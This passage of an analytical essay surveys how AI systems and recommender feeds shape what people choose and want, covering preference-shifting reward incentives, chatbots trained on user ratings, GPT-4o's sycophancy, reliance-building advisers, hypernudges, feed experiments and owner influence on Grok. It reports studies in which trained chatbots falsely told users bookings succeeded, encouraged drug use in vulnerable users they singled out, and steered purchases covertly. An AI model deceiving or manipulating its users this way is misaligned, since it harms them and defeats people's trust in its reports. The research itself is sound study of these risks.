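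The reward function normally stays the same. Carroll and colleagues let it change by adding the person's state of mind, written θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person judges events. The transition rule also gives the probability of each next state of mind, so the system's actions can change the person. Each state of mind has its own reward function, Rθ, so the same step can score low with the person as they were before the change and high with the person afterward.

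Somebody has to decide which score counts. The most obvious choice is to let the person judge each step as it happens:

total reward = sum over all steps t of Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Recommender systems that learn from clicks do roughly this, since each click comes from the user as he or she is at that moment.

The paper's main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At every step, a system either shows him some or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

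| Who judges the step | Showing conspiracy theories | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Changed Bob | 100 | −100 |

The first time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the original Bob is the judge and the system loses 100. From then on the changed Bob is the judge, and it earns 100 a step. Over n steps the totals are:

always showing them: −100 + 100(n − 1) = 100n − 200

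never showing them: 10n

Over two steps, the system earns a total reward of 0 if it influences Bob and 20 if it leaves him alone. Over three steps, it earns 100 if it influences him and 30 if it leaves him alone, and the gap grows as the period lengthens. So over any period longer than two steps, the system does best by always influencing him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first. If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by making the change, however much this lowers scores at first. They measure influence against how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing, which is the same kind of baseline that Dahl's definition of power needs.

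The changed Bob's large gains would justify changing him only if a point means the same to both Bobs. The original Bob could object more strongly by giving the change a score low enough to outweigh all the later gains. The changed Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the model has no rule for where this should stop. Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers, so the example shows that such an incentive can exist, but not how common it is.

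### Why no choice of judge works

Developers could score every step by what Bob wanted at the start, so that the system would gain nothing from giving him new preferences. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a believer, the system does best by keeping him one. If he lost interest by chance, it would win him back, against his wishes at the time. Regularly asking him what he wants would not necessarily help, since he would ask for more of the same if he were still a believer. A therapy chatbot trained this way could keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that a patient would otherwise have come to question.

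Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him at it even while he was miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, and each of them can fail.

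| Whose preferences score the steps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each step | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving of it |
| The person's at the start | The system entrenches bad preferences, or pursues an ambition the person has come to regret |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system does not help the person develop better ones, and would still push the poet into poetry |
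| The person's at each step, but the system must leave their development unchanged | The system may be unable to do anything useful |
| The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Influence that pays off at once remains worthwhile, and the system is less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than doing nothing | Often the only permissible action is to do nothing |

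Changing how far ahead the system plans does not solve the problem either. A misleading headline wins a click now but leaves readers disappointed with later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead would use such headlines, while one that looks further would avoid them, which is partly why YouTube experimented with planning further ahead. But the system leaves Bob alone only if it does not look far ahead.

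The most persuasive argument against a general solution is an example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. Because the numbers are identical, no objective that uses only them can do both, whether it is one of the eight in the table or one nobody has thought of yet. A fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but developers would have to know which details mattered and learn them from users. Lukes faced the same difficulty in 1974, when he needed a view of B's interests to distinguish domination from help.

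### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot directly on its users' ratings. The researchers mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the trained version, and repeated the process.

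Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some simulated users wanted to take drugs or commit violence and approved of replies that supported this, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. It also learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the ticket-booking tool had failed, because users who heard about the error tended to give a thumbs-down.

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues ran a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2 per cent of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The descriptions suggested that vulnerable users were gullible or overdependent, but the result also held with other cues. Training on ratings doesn't reward a chatbot for treating users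 alike if it can tell what each of them will approve of.

This makes the problem hard to find by testing. Even when all users were vulnerable, the trained chatbots often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When 2 per cent were vulnerable, there was no difference. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the behaviour, even when the examples made up to three-quarters of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped falsely telling users that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk them out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

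These experiments are good evidence about how flawed ratings affect training, but the users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments also provide little evidence about changing what people want, because most of the chatbots exploited wishes or blind spots that users already had, in conversations of only one or two replies. In the setting closest to Bob's case, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly, so it learned to leave out the risks and make users more likely to try. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much. They could not properly test the prediction that longer planning makes influence more worthwhile.

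### Ratings from real users

Meta has since trained a model on reactions from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart, or "Love" reaction, that people can add to a message from the company's chatbot. They chose it partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a second model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, and added its predictions to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety.

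The researchers then randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot. A version trained with a small weight on predicted hearts received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the baseline, and one trained with a larger weight received 28 per cent more. The clearest change was a more cheerful tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the model began ending messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to close a conversation.

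This shows that training can find and exploit a quirk in how real people give feedback. But only about one message in a thousand normally receives a heart, so an increase of 28 per cent amounts to about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. A person who returns a friendly goodbye has not necessarily changed. Han and colleagues measured reactions and did not examine whether users came to want different things.

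OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believed that the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

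Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' response. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. OpenAI later called the decision to launch a mistake.

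User ratings evidently played a part, but the company's explanation was an early assessment and does not separate their effect from that of the other changes, to memory and fresher data. The trial also had a more basic weakness, because a test that measures approval will count a model as improved if it has become better at winning approval. The episode lasted only a few days, so it is not evidence that anyone's preferences changed, although the three-week experiment with an agreeable chatbot suggests that longer exposure can have small effects.

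OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help if people eventually tire of flattery, as readers tire of misleading headlines. But if they come to depend on flattery or like it more, training for long-term satisfaction would still reward it, as in the examples of Alice and Bob.

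*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, can make the model agree with users more. If raters prefer agreeable answers, the model that predicts their ratings can learn that preference, and further training then amplifies it. The paper proposes a correction that prevents agreement from rising during post-training while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced. This correction deals with one behaviour that developers have already identified. Developers could also penalize unwanted changes in users' preferences, but they would first need a way to tell which changes are unwanted.

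### Advice that makes itself harder to ignore

A chatbot can also gain influence because its user gets into the habit of following its advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that can only talk and a person who is always free to ignore it. Reliance is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice, from 0 to 1. The person otherwise does what they would have done anyway. After each round, reliance changes as follows:

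next reliance = (1 − d) × reliance + h × (1 − reliance)

Here d is the share of existing reliance that fades in each round, and h is how strongly the adviser's messages build new reliance. Growth slows as reliance rises, because h applies only to the part of the person's behaviour that does not yet follow the advice. If d is 0.05 and h is 0.2, a person who starts at zero reaches 0.2 after one round, 0.35 after two and about 0.46 after three. Reliance settles where the amount that fades equals the amount that grows:

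0.05 × reliance = 0.2 × (1 − reliance), so reliance = 0.2 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8

At that point the person follows the advice four times out of five.

In each round, an adviser scored on approval can give either the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful message that encourages dependence. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate the same answer more highly. Building reliance therefore lowers approval in the current round but raises it in every later one.

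In Oberman's main example, a message that builds reliance costs 0.1 points of approval. It raises a new user's reliance by 0.01, and each 0.01 of reliance adds 0.01 points of approval to every later round. Reliance does not fade during a session, and each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before. The best time to invest is the first round, when the most rounds remain and the person has the most room to become reliant. In a session of fifteen rounds, the investment has fourteen rounds in which to pay off:

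0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This return is less than the 0.1 the adviser loses by building reliance, so it always does best by giving the most helpful answer. A sixteenth round adds one more term and raises the return to about 0.102, which makes it worthwhile to build reliance in the first round. If the relationship has no fixed end and the other numbers stay the same, building reliance remains worthwhile for 64 rounds, by which time the person follows the advice about 47 per cent of the time.

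The adviser and its rewards are the same in the fifteen-round and sixteen-round sessions. A developer who tested it only in short sessions would find it perfectly helpful, but could not infer from this how it would behave with a user it remembered for a year. Wiping its memory every fifteen rounds would remove the incentive, but users would lose the benefits of continuity. A limit on reliance, enforced from outside the conversation, would restrict how much more control the user could lose, but the adviser might still gain by building reliance up to that limit. Neither measure would reverse the effects of advice the user had already followed.

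The exact threshold matters little because it depends on invented numbers. The main assumption, which Oberman does not measure, is that reliance increases approval. Without it, training would not reward the adviser for building reliance. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

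In Oberman's account, the person's goals don't change. Someone who has followed an app's directions for a year may no longer be able to find the way alone, but still wants to reach the same places. Oberman relates this loss of control to the accounts of power by Dahl and by Bachrach and Baratz. Oberman leaves Lukes's third dimension of power, which involves changing what people want, to future work.

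## Choice architecture that adapts to each person

Oberman's adviser influences people by telling them what to do. Software can also influence them by choosing which options they see, in what order and with what emphasis. This arrangement of options is called choice architecture. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defined a nudge as any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting fruit in front of the chocolate cake, which they can still take. An employer nudges staff with a default by enrolling them in a pension unless they opt out.

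### The hypernudge loop

The cafeteria manager arranges the food once, for everybody. The legal scholar Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, pointed out that software can rearrange the options for each person and keep doing so as new data arrive, which she called a hypernudge. She compared a speed hump, which slows ambulances as well as reckless drivers, with Google Maps, which works out a new route from the car's position and the current traffic if a driver ignores a suggested turn.

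The software repeatedly collects data about a person, predicts how they will respond to different options, rearranges the options, observes what they do and updates its predictions. For example, developers might set an AI assistant to pick three news stories out of 200 for a woman each morning and to maximize the number she opens.

| Step | What the assistant does | What she can notice or object to |
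|---|---|---|
| Collect | Records which stories she opens and how long she reads | She can refuse in the settings, if she finds and understands them |
| Predict | Estimates her chance of opening each of the 200 stories | Nothing, unless the company shows her the estimates |
| Rearrange | Shows the three likeliest, perhaps with headlines worded for her | She sees three stories but not the other 197, and can ask for more |
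| Observe | Records that she opened a story about a burglary | She knows she opened it, but perhaps not that this affects tomorrow's stories |
| Update | Raises its estimates for crime stories | After some weeks she may see more crime, but cannot tell whether the news or the selection has changed |

A reader's best chance to object is when the stories appear, but she can't object to the omission of a story she has never heard of. This resembles the agenda control Bachrach and Baratz described, applied to one reader at a time. Refusing at the start is also difficult. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year.

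An assistant that writes its own recommendations is harder to inspect than a shop or a search engine. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) notes that a language model can put together a short list of brands as it answers, without a manager choosing them. Outsiders have no shelf or catalogue to examine, so they have to ask the model many questions and see which brands come up.

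### How much ordinary nudges change

Yeung calls hypernudges extremely powerful, but ordinary nudges once looked powerful too. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies covering over two million people and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, later revised to 0.43. Changing how options were organised, for example by setting a default, worked better than describing them differently or reminding people of their intentions.

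Journals are more likely to publish positive results, though, and this alone could produce such an average. Imagine that many teams test a useless nudge, each on 100 people, half of whom receive it. Their estimates will vary by chance around zero, with a typical error of 0.2 standard deviations. If journals publish only statistically significant successes, here estimates above about 0.39, the published effects will average 0.47.

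*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same studies. It combined several statistical models of how selective publication might have distorted the results, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. The average effect fell to 0.04. The evidence strongly supported an average effect of zero for nudges that only provide information, but was inconclusive for nudges that reorganise the options. The effects of most kinds of nudge still varied, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not.

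Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that these corrections assume true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that almost as many nudges backfire as succeed, yet 91 per cent of the published estimates were positive. Researchers may have hidden the failures, or perhaps few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot. The published data cannot show which explanation is right.

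The average may also be meaningless. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, looked at the largest and smallest effects on food choices. The largest, at 3.08 standard deviations, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions of pasta, so customers ate more of it. One of the researchers behind that experiment said it had not involved a nudge. The smallest came from an online menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately. Someone planning a reminder or a new default would learn little from the average of these two effects.

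DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of unpublished failures by obtaining every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, which test nudges for governments. In these 126 trials, involving 23 million people, nudges raised the share who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves. The 1.4-point average is the best guide to what an ordinary government nudge achieves, although a strong default can do much more.

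### Whether personalization adds much

Personalization can improve on a single nudge only if different nudges work best for different people. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, illustrate this with a shop that can send its customers message A, "sale ends today", or message B, which warns that few items are left. Spending depends on the message and on a customer's income score, x, which averages 5 and seldom exceeds 8:

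spending after A = 22 + 0.5x

spending after B = 34 − 1.5x

Customers spend the same after either message when x is 6. Those below that spend more after B, and the quarter or so above it spend more after A. Sending everyone B brings in 26.5 per customer, and sending each customer the better message brings in 26.9. In a second example, B starts from 39 and A from 17, and the lines do not cross until x is 11. Customers still respond differently, but B is best for practically all of them, so personalization gains almost nothing.

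Shchetkina and Berman then examined two large trials of messages encouraging flu vaccination, one with 22 messages and the other with 19. They estimated that choosing a message for each person would have increased vaccinations by 4 per cent over the best single message in the first trial and by 18 per cent in the second. If the best single message had led 30 per cent of people to get vaccinated, these gains would have raised the figure to about 31 and 35 per cent. Much of the difference arose because the researchers in the second trial knew more about each person.

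Newer trials test software that adapts its messages over time, but they mostly compare the whole system with something much simpler. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a health programme with about 170,000 people, some of whom received personalized nudges for 12 weeks. People who received nudges took more steps a day than those who did not, by 6.2 per cent in a small, less active group and 1.9 per cent in a much larger one.

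In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to Yeung's loop. Every week, students in Beijing dormitories received a report on their electricity and hot water use. For one group, a language model added suggestions based on each student's circumstances, recent use and earlier replies. That group cut its electricity use by 32 per cent from its pre-trial level, compared with 16 per cent for students who received the report without suggestions. The hot water result was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The electricity result is encouraging because it comes from meter readings, but no group received generic suggestions, so students may have responded to having any practical suggestions at all rather than to the personalization.

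AI assistants can steer choices much further. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone picking at random would get one about 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and which.

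| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

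Placing the sponsored books first had little effect, but when the chatbot promoted them, the share of people who chose them rose from 26.8% to 61.2%. In Dahl's terms, the chatbot's power over the choice was the difference, about 0.34. A chatbot can adapt its pitch as the customer replies, but no version gave everyone the same pitch, so the experiment does not show how much the adaptation contributed. In the experiments on political persuasion, personal details added little to the effect.

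Wording alone can also steer a choice. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, offered 529 people coffees or hotels that suited their stated preferences. Explanations that plainly stated an option's environmental record left choices essentially unchanged. When a language model framed the same information more persuasively, 69 per cent chose a sustainable option, and when it appealed to what other people choose, 67 per cent did.

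### Steering a choice and changing a want

Somebody who picks a sponsored thriller may like thrillers no more than before. Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their book for a dollar. About a third kept it, with no clear difference between those the chatbot had persuaded and the others. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had met a persuasive chatbot. Most of those who had kept their book therefore still wanted it, though perhaps only because several books would have pleased them equally.

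In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with an AI, which in some groups had a hidden aim. The hidden aims changed both how people rated their options and what they decided. But people gave these ratings after a single interaction, and a new belief about an option can change its rating even if the person's preferences stay the same.

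The woman with the news assistant shows why repeated choices can mislead an observer. Suppose she opens 30 per cent of the crime stories she sees and 20 per cent of those about local or foreign affairs. The number of crime stories she reads is

stories shown × chance of opening each

If the assistant starts with one story of each kind a day, she reads 0.3 crime stories a day on average. Once it has learned her habits and shows her three crime stories a day, she reads 0.9. She reads three times as many crime stories, but her taste for them is the same, since she still opens 30% of those she is shown. To find out whether the assistant has changed her taste, someone would have to bring back the original mix. If she then opens half of the crime stories, or goes looking for more, her taste has changed.

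Repeated steering could bring this about in several ways. Reading about crime over breakfast may become a habit that she no longer thinks about. Seeing something often can also make people like it. The psychologist Robert Zajonc reported in 1968 that people came to prefer unfamiliar words and symbols after seeing them repeatedly. Because she sees no foreign news, she has less chance to become interested in it. She may also follow social media accounts that the software recommends. Their posts will keep arriving even if she later turns the recommendations off, and they may change her tastes over time.

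Ordinary nudges seem mostly to steer people's choices rather than change what they want. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. Social media feeds are a better test of whether steering can change what people want, because people see them many times a day for years.

### Experiments on social media feeds

During the 2020 American election campaign, academics and researchers at Meta altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months. In one experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some people's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks by what it predicts each user will find engaging, with a chronological feed that showed the newest posts first. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part. People with chronological feeds spent much less time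 on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less abusive language. Their views on policy, their hostility to the other party and their knowledge of politics did not detectably change.

Two related experiments on Facebook gave similar results. When Guess and colleagues removed posts that other users had reshared, people saw far less political news and knew less about current events, but their polarisation did not change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut what people saw from sources that shared their politics by about a third. This changed none of the eight political attitudes they had planned to measure.

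These results are strong evidence of the effect of changing one feature of a feed for three months. But the participants had already spent years with ranked feeds, and their friends still used them. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Facebook had adopted emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the study may have been less harmful than usual.

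An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, had a different result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned about 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from a chronological feed to the ranked one made users more active and moved some of their opinions to the right. They gave more priority to issues that Republicans emphasise and took more conservative views of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party loyalty and their dislike of the other party did not change significantly.

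Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed more conservative content and less from traditional news organisations, and it led users to follow conservative activists. Users kept following them after the ranking was switched off, so the activists' posts also appeared in the chronological feed.

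This could also explain why the Meta experiments found so little, since they only removed ranking. The study is the best evidence that a feed can keep influencing people after it is switched off, but it does not directly show how long the new opinions lasted. The people who started with chronological feeds had chosen an unusual setting, so they may have responded differently from other users. Opinions about an investigation can also change with beliefs about the facts, and party loyalty stayed stable, which suggests that people's deeper commitments had not changed.

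The kind of post a feed promotes also matters. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democracy, then moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers targeted the content most likely to affect those feelings, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out.

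### Manipulation and the impossibility of neutral design

Yeung argues that hypernudges can manipulate people even when nobody lies to them. Many nudges exploit quirks of attention and judgement, so they bypass the reasoning a person would normally use to decide. Hypernudges are also hidden inside complex algorithms that companies keep secret, and a company can use them for its own ends. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to subvert their decision-making. Personal data can reveal those weaknesses, and the influence can stay hidden because people soon stop noticing the technology they use every day.

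Consent does not easily solve this. Yeung holds that agreeing to share data is not the same as agreeing to be deceived. She imagines Facebook telling users that it arranges their feeds to favour its preferred candidates. Users who read the notice could leave, but few would read it.

In the book experiment, warnings and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, while an instruction to be subtle weakened it. These results cast doubt on the philosopher Luc Bovens's claim, quoted by Yeung, that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark". If manipulation has to be hidden, the labelled chatbot was not manipulating people who understood the labels, although it steered nearly as many people as the unlabelled one. Openness therefore makes influence easier to object to but does not necessarily weaken it.

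Thaler and Sunstein reply to critics of nudging that every arrangement influences people. A cafeteria manager has to put the food somewhere, and whatever comes first will sell better. A news assistant also has to put stories in some order. Alphabetical order favours some newspapers over others, and newest-first favours whoever posts most often. A random order favours nobody in the long run, but still affects what a person reads today. In the Facebook experiment, for example, the apparently neutral chronological feed showed people more from untrustworthy sources.

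This is a good answer to anyone who demands a design with no influence, but it does not show that all designs are equally acceptable. Yeung grants that other people's actions always limit our options, as when a stranger takes the last seat at a bar. But the stranger has not studied our weaknesses or arranged the room to keep us drinking. A company has to put its options in some order, but it can decide whether to base that order on each customer's weaknesses and whether to tell customers its aim.

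It also doesn't settle who should arrange the choices. In a 2025 preface to *Power* published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes treats nudging as a question about power and asks who gets to nudge whom. The woman with the news assistant could have more say. The assistant could select stories she says she wants to know about, rather than maximize the number she opens, and let her compare its choices with a different selection. It would still influence what she reads, but she could see its aim and change it.

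## Owners, advertisers and governments as filters on language models

The company behind a news assistant is also open to influence from its investors, any advertisers it has, and a government that can regulate it or buy from it. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that pressures like these shape American news even though nobody formally censors it. They called their theory the propaganda model.

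### Five filters

Herman and Chomsky described five filters that news has to pass through. Each has a possible counterpart in the making of a chatbot.

| Filter | How it affects a newspaper | Where it could affect a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | High costs leave papers in the hands of rich people and large firms | Owners and investors choose the managers and the aims |
| Advertising | Papers avoid content that advertisers dislike | Companies favour answers and subjects that suit advertisers |
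| Sourcing | Reporters depend on officials, businesses and their experts | Models learn from text that somebody has supplied |
| Flak, or organized complaint | Lawsuits, threats and campaigns make editors cautious | The same pressures make developers cautious |
| Ruling ideology | Journalists share assumptions, such as anticommunism in the 1980s | Rule-writers and raters share assumptions about good answers |

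The ownership filter depends on cost, which Herman and Chomsky trace through British newspapers. In 1837 a national weekly cost less than £1,000 to start, but by 1867 a London daily cost about £50,000. The Sunday Express, launched in 1918, spent over £2 million before it broke even. Rising costs suppressed the radical working-class press after government prosecutions and special taxes had failed to do so.

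Even without central orders, honest reporters can produce news that suits the powerful, because they work within limits they no longer notice. Herman (2000), in *The Propaganda Model*, compares the result to a "guided market system". He accepts that owners and governments sometimes intervene directly, but considers this much less important than the limits people have internalized.

### Comparing matched events

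Herman and Chomsky tested the theory by comparing news coverage of pairs of similar events in which American interests were on opposite sides. Monthly Review's *The Propaganda Model Revisited* describes one pair. In 1980, members of El Salvador's US-backed National Guard murdered four American Catholic missionaries. In 1984, Poland's Communist authorities murdered a dissident priest, Jerzy Popiełuszko. By Herman and Chomsky's count, the New York Times ran 78 articles about the priest and 26 about the four women. The Polish case gives a baseline for how much coverage such a murder could receive when it embarrassed a rival government.

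Lang and Lang (2004), in *Noam Chomsky and the Manufacture of Consent for American Foreign Policy*, accept that the filters exist but object that Chomsky picked his cases to make a political point and gave too little information about sampling and coding. Most of the cases also concerned foreign news, where reporters have few contacts of their own and rely heavily on embassies. The objection is sound, because hand-picked pairs of cases can show bias in those cases but not how common bias is.

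Another criticism is that the book never shows the filters affecting coverage. Mills, in *The Legacy of Edward Herman*, points out that it has strong evidence about coverage but doesn't show that the institutions in its theory caused it. Even the theory's leading supporters, in *The Propaganda Model and Black Boxes?* (2018), debate whether anyone needs to observe the filters operating. Herman replies that asking reporters about their motives would achieve little, since they may not know the sources of their own bias. He may be right, but that does not show which filter produced the coverage, or whether something else did.

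Critics also asked why so many Americans opposed President Reagan's policy in Central America if the press was so compliant. Herman answers that the theory describes how the media behave, not how well they persuade. The answer is fair, but it means the propaganda model alone cannot establish third-dimensional power, which requires a change in what people believe or want. Herman adds that the media allow more debate when powerful people disagree. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a supporter can explain away critical coverage by finding a disagreement among the powerful afterwards.

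### Owners and the case of Grok

Training a leading language model costs far more than starting a newspaper ever did, so few companies can do it. The clearest evidence of an owner's influence comes from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers users publicly on Musk's social network, X.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had standing instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI attributed this to an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions.

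In June, Grok answered that right-wing political violence in America had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk publicly called this false, accused Grok of parroting the established media, and said he was working on it. In July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X. The company deleted posts, withdrew the instruction and apologised.

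The New York Times later asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, the answers to more than half had moved right, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues. An owner can therefore change a chatbot's politics within weeks, though not very precisely.

Most of these were direct interventions, which Herman considered secondary. Another episode that July is closer to his theory. Users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that the model had no opinions of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. By this account, nobody had instructed the model to defer to its owner. xAI then changed the model's instructions to stop this behavior.

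There is much less evidence about other owners. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, but there is no comparable public record of these investors changing the models' answers.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By late October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August.

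The advertisements in ChatGPT have mostly been short texts in a section labelled "sponsored" beneath the chat. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to test pictures as well, and that Plus and Pro subscribers see no advertisements. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) describes how a language model works out what a user wants over several messages and runs an auction among advertisers.

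OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, and there is no public evidence that it does. Keeping ads out of the answers matters because, in the book-buying experiment, a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles in its own words steered far more people to those titles than one that only listed them first.

Herman and Chomsky worried less about hidden promotion than about advertisers wanting agreeable surroundings. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announces work on "brand suitability", meaning whether a company would want its advertisement next to particular content. If advertisers avoid conversations about war or debt, OpenAI will earn less from those conversations and have more reason to improve its answers about kitchens and holidays. Nothing yet shows that this has happened. OpenAI also depends less on advertisers than many newspapers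 did. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, but describes it as one source of income alongside subscriptions and sales to businesses.

### Training text

Language models are trained on text, and governments provide a great deal of it for free, while many newspapers charge for theirs. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigated how this affects the models' answers, starting with China.

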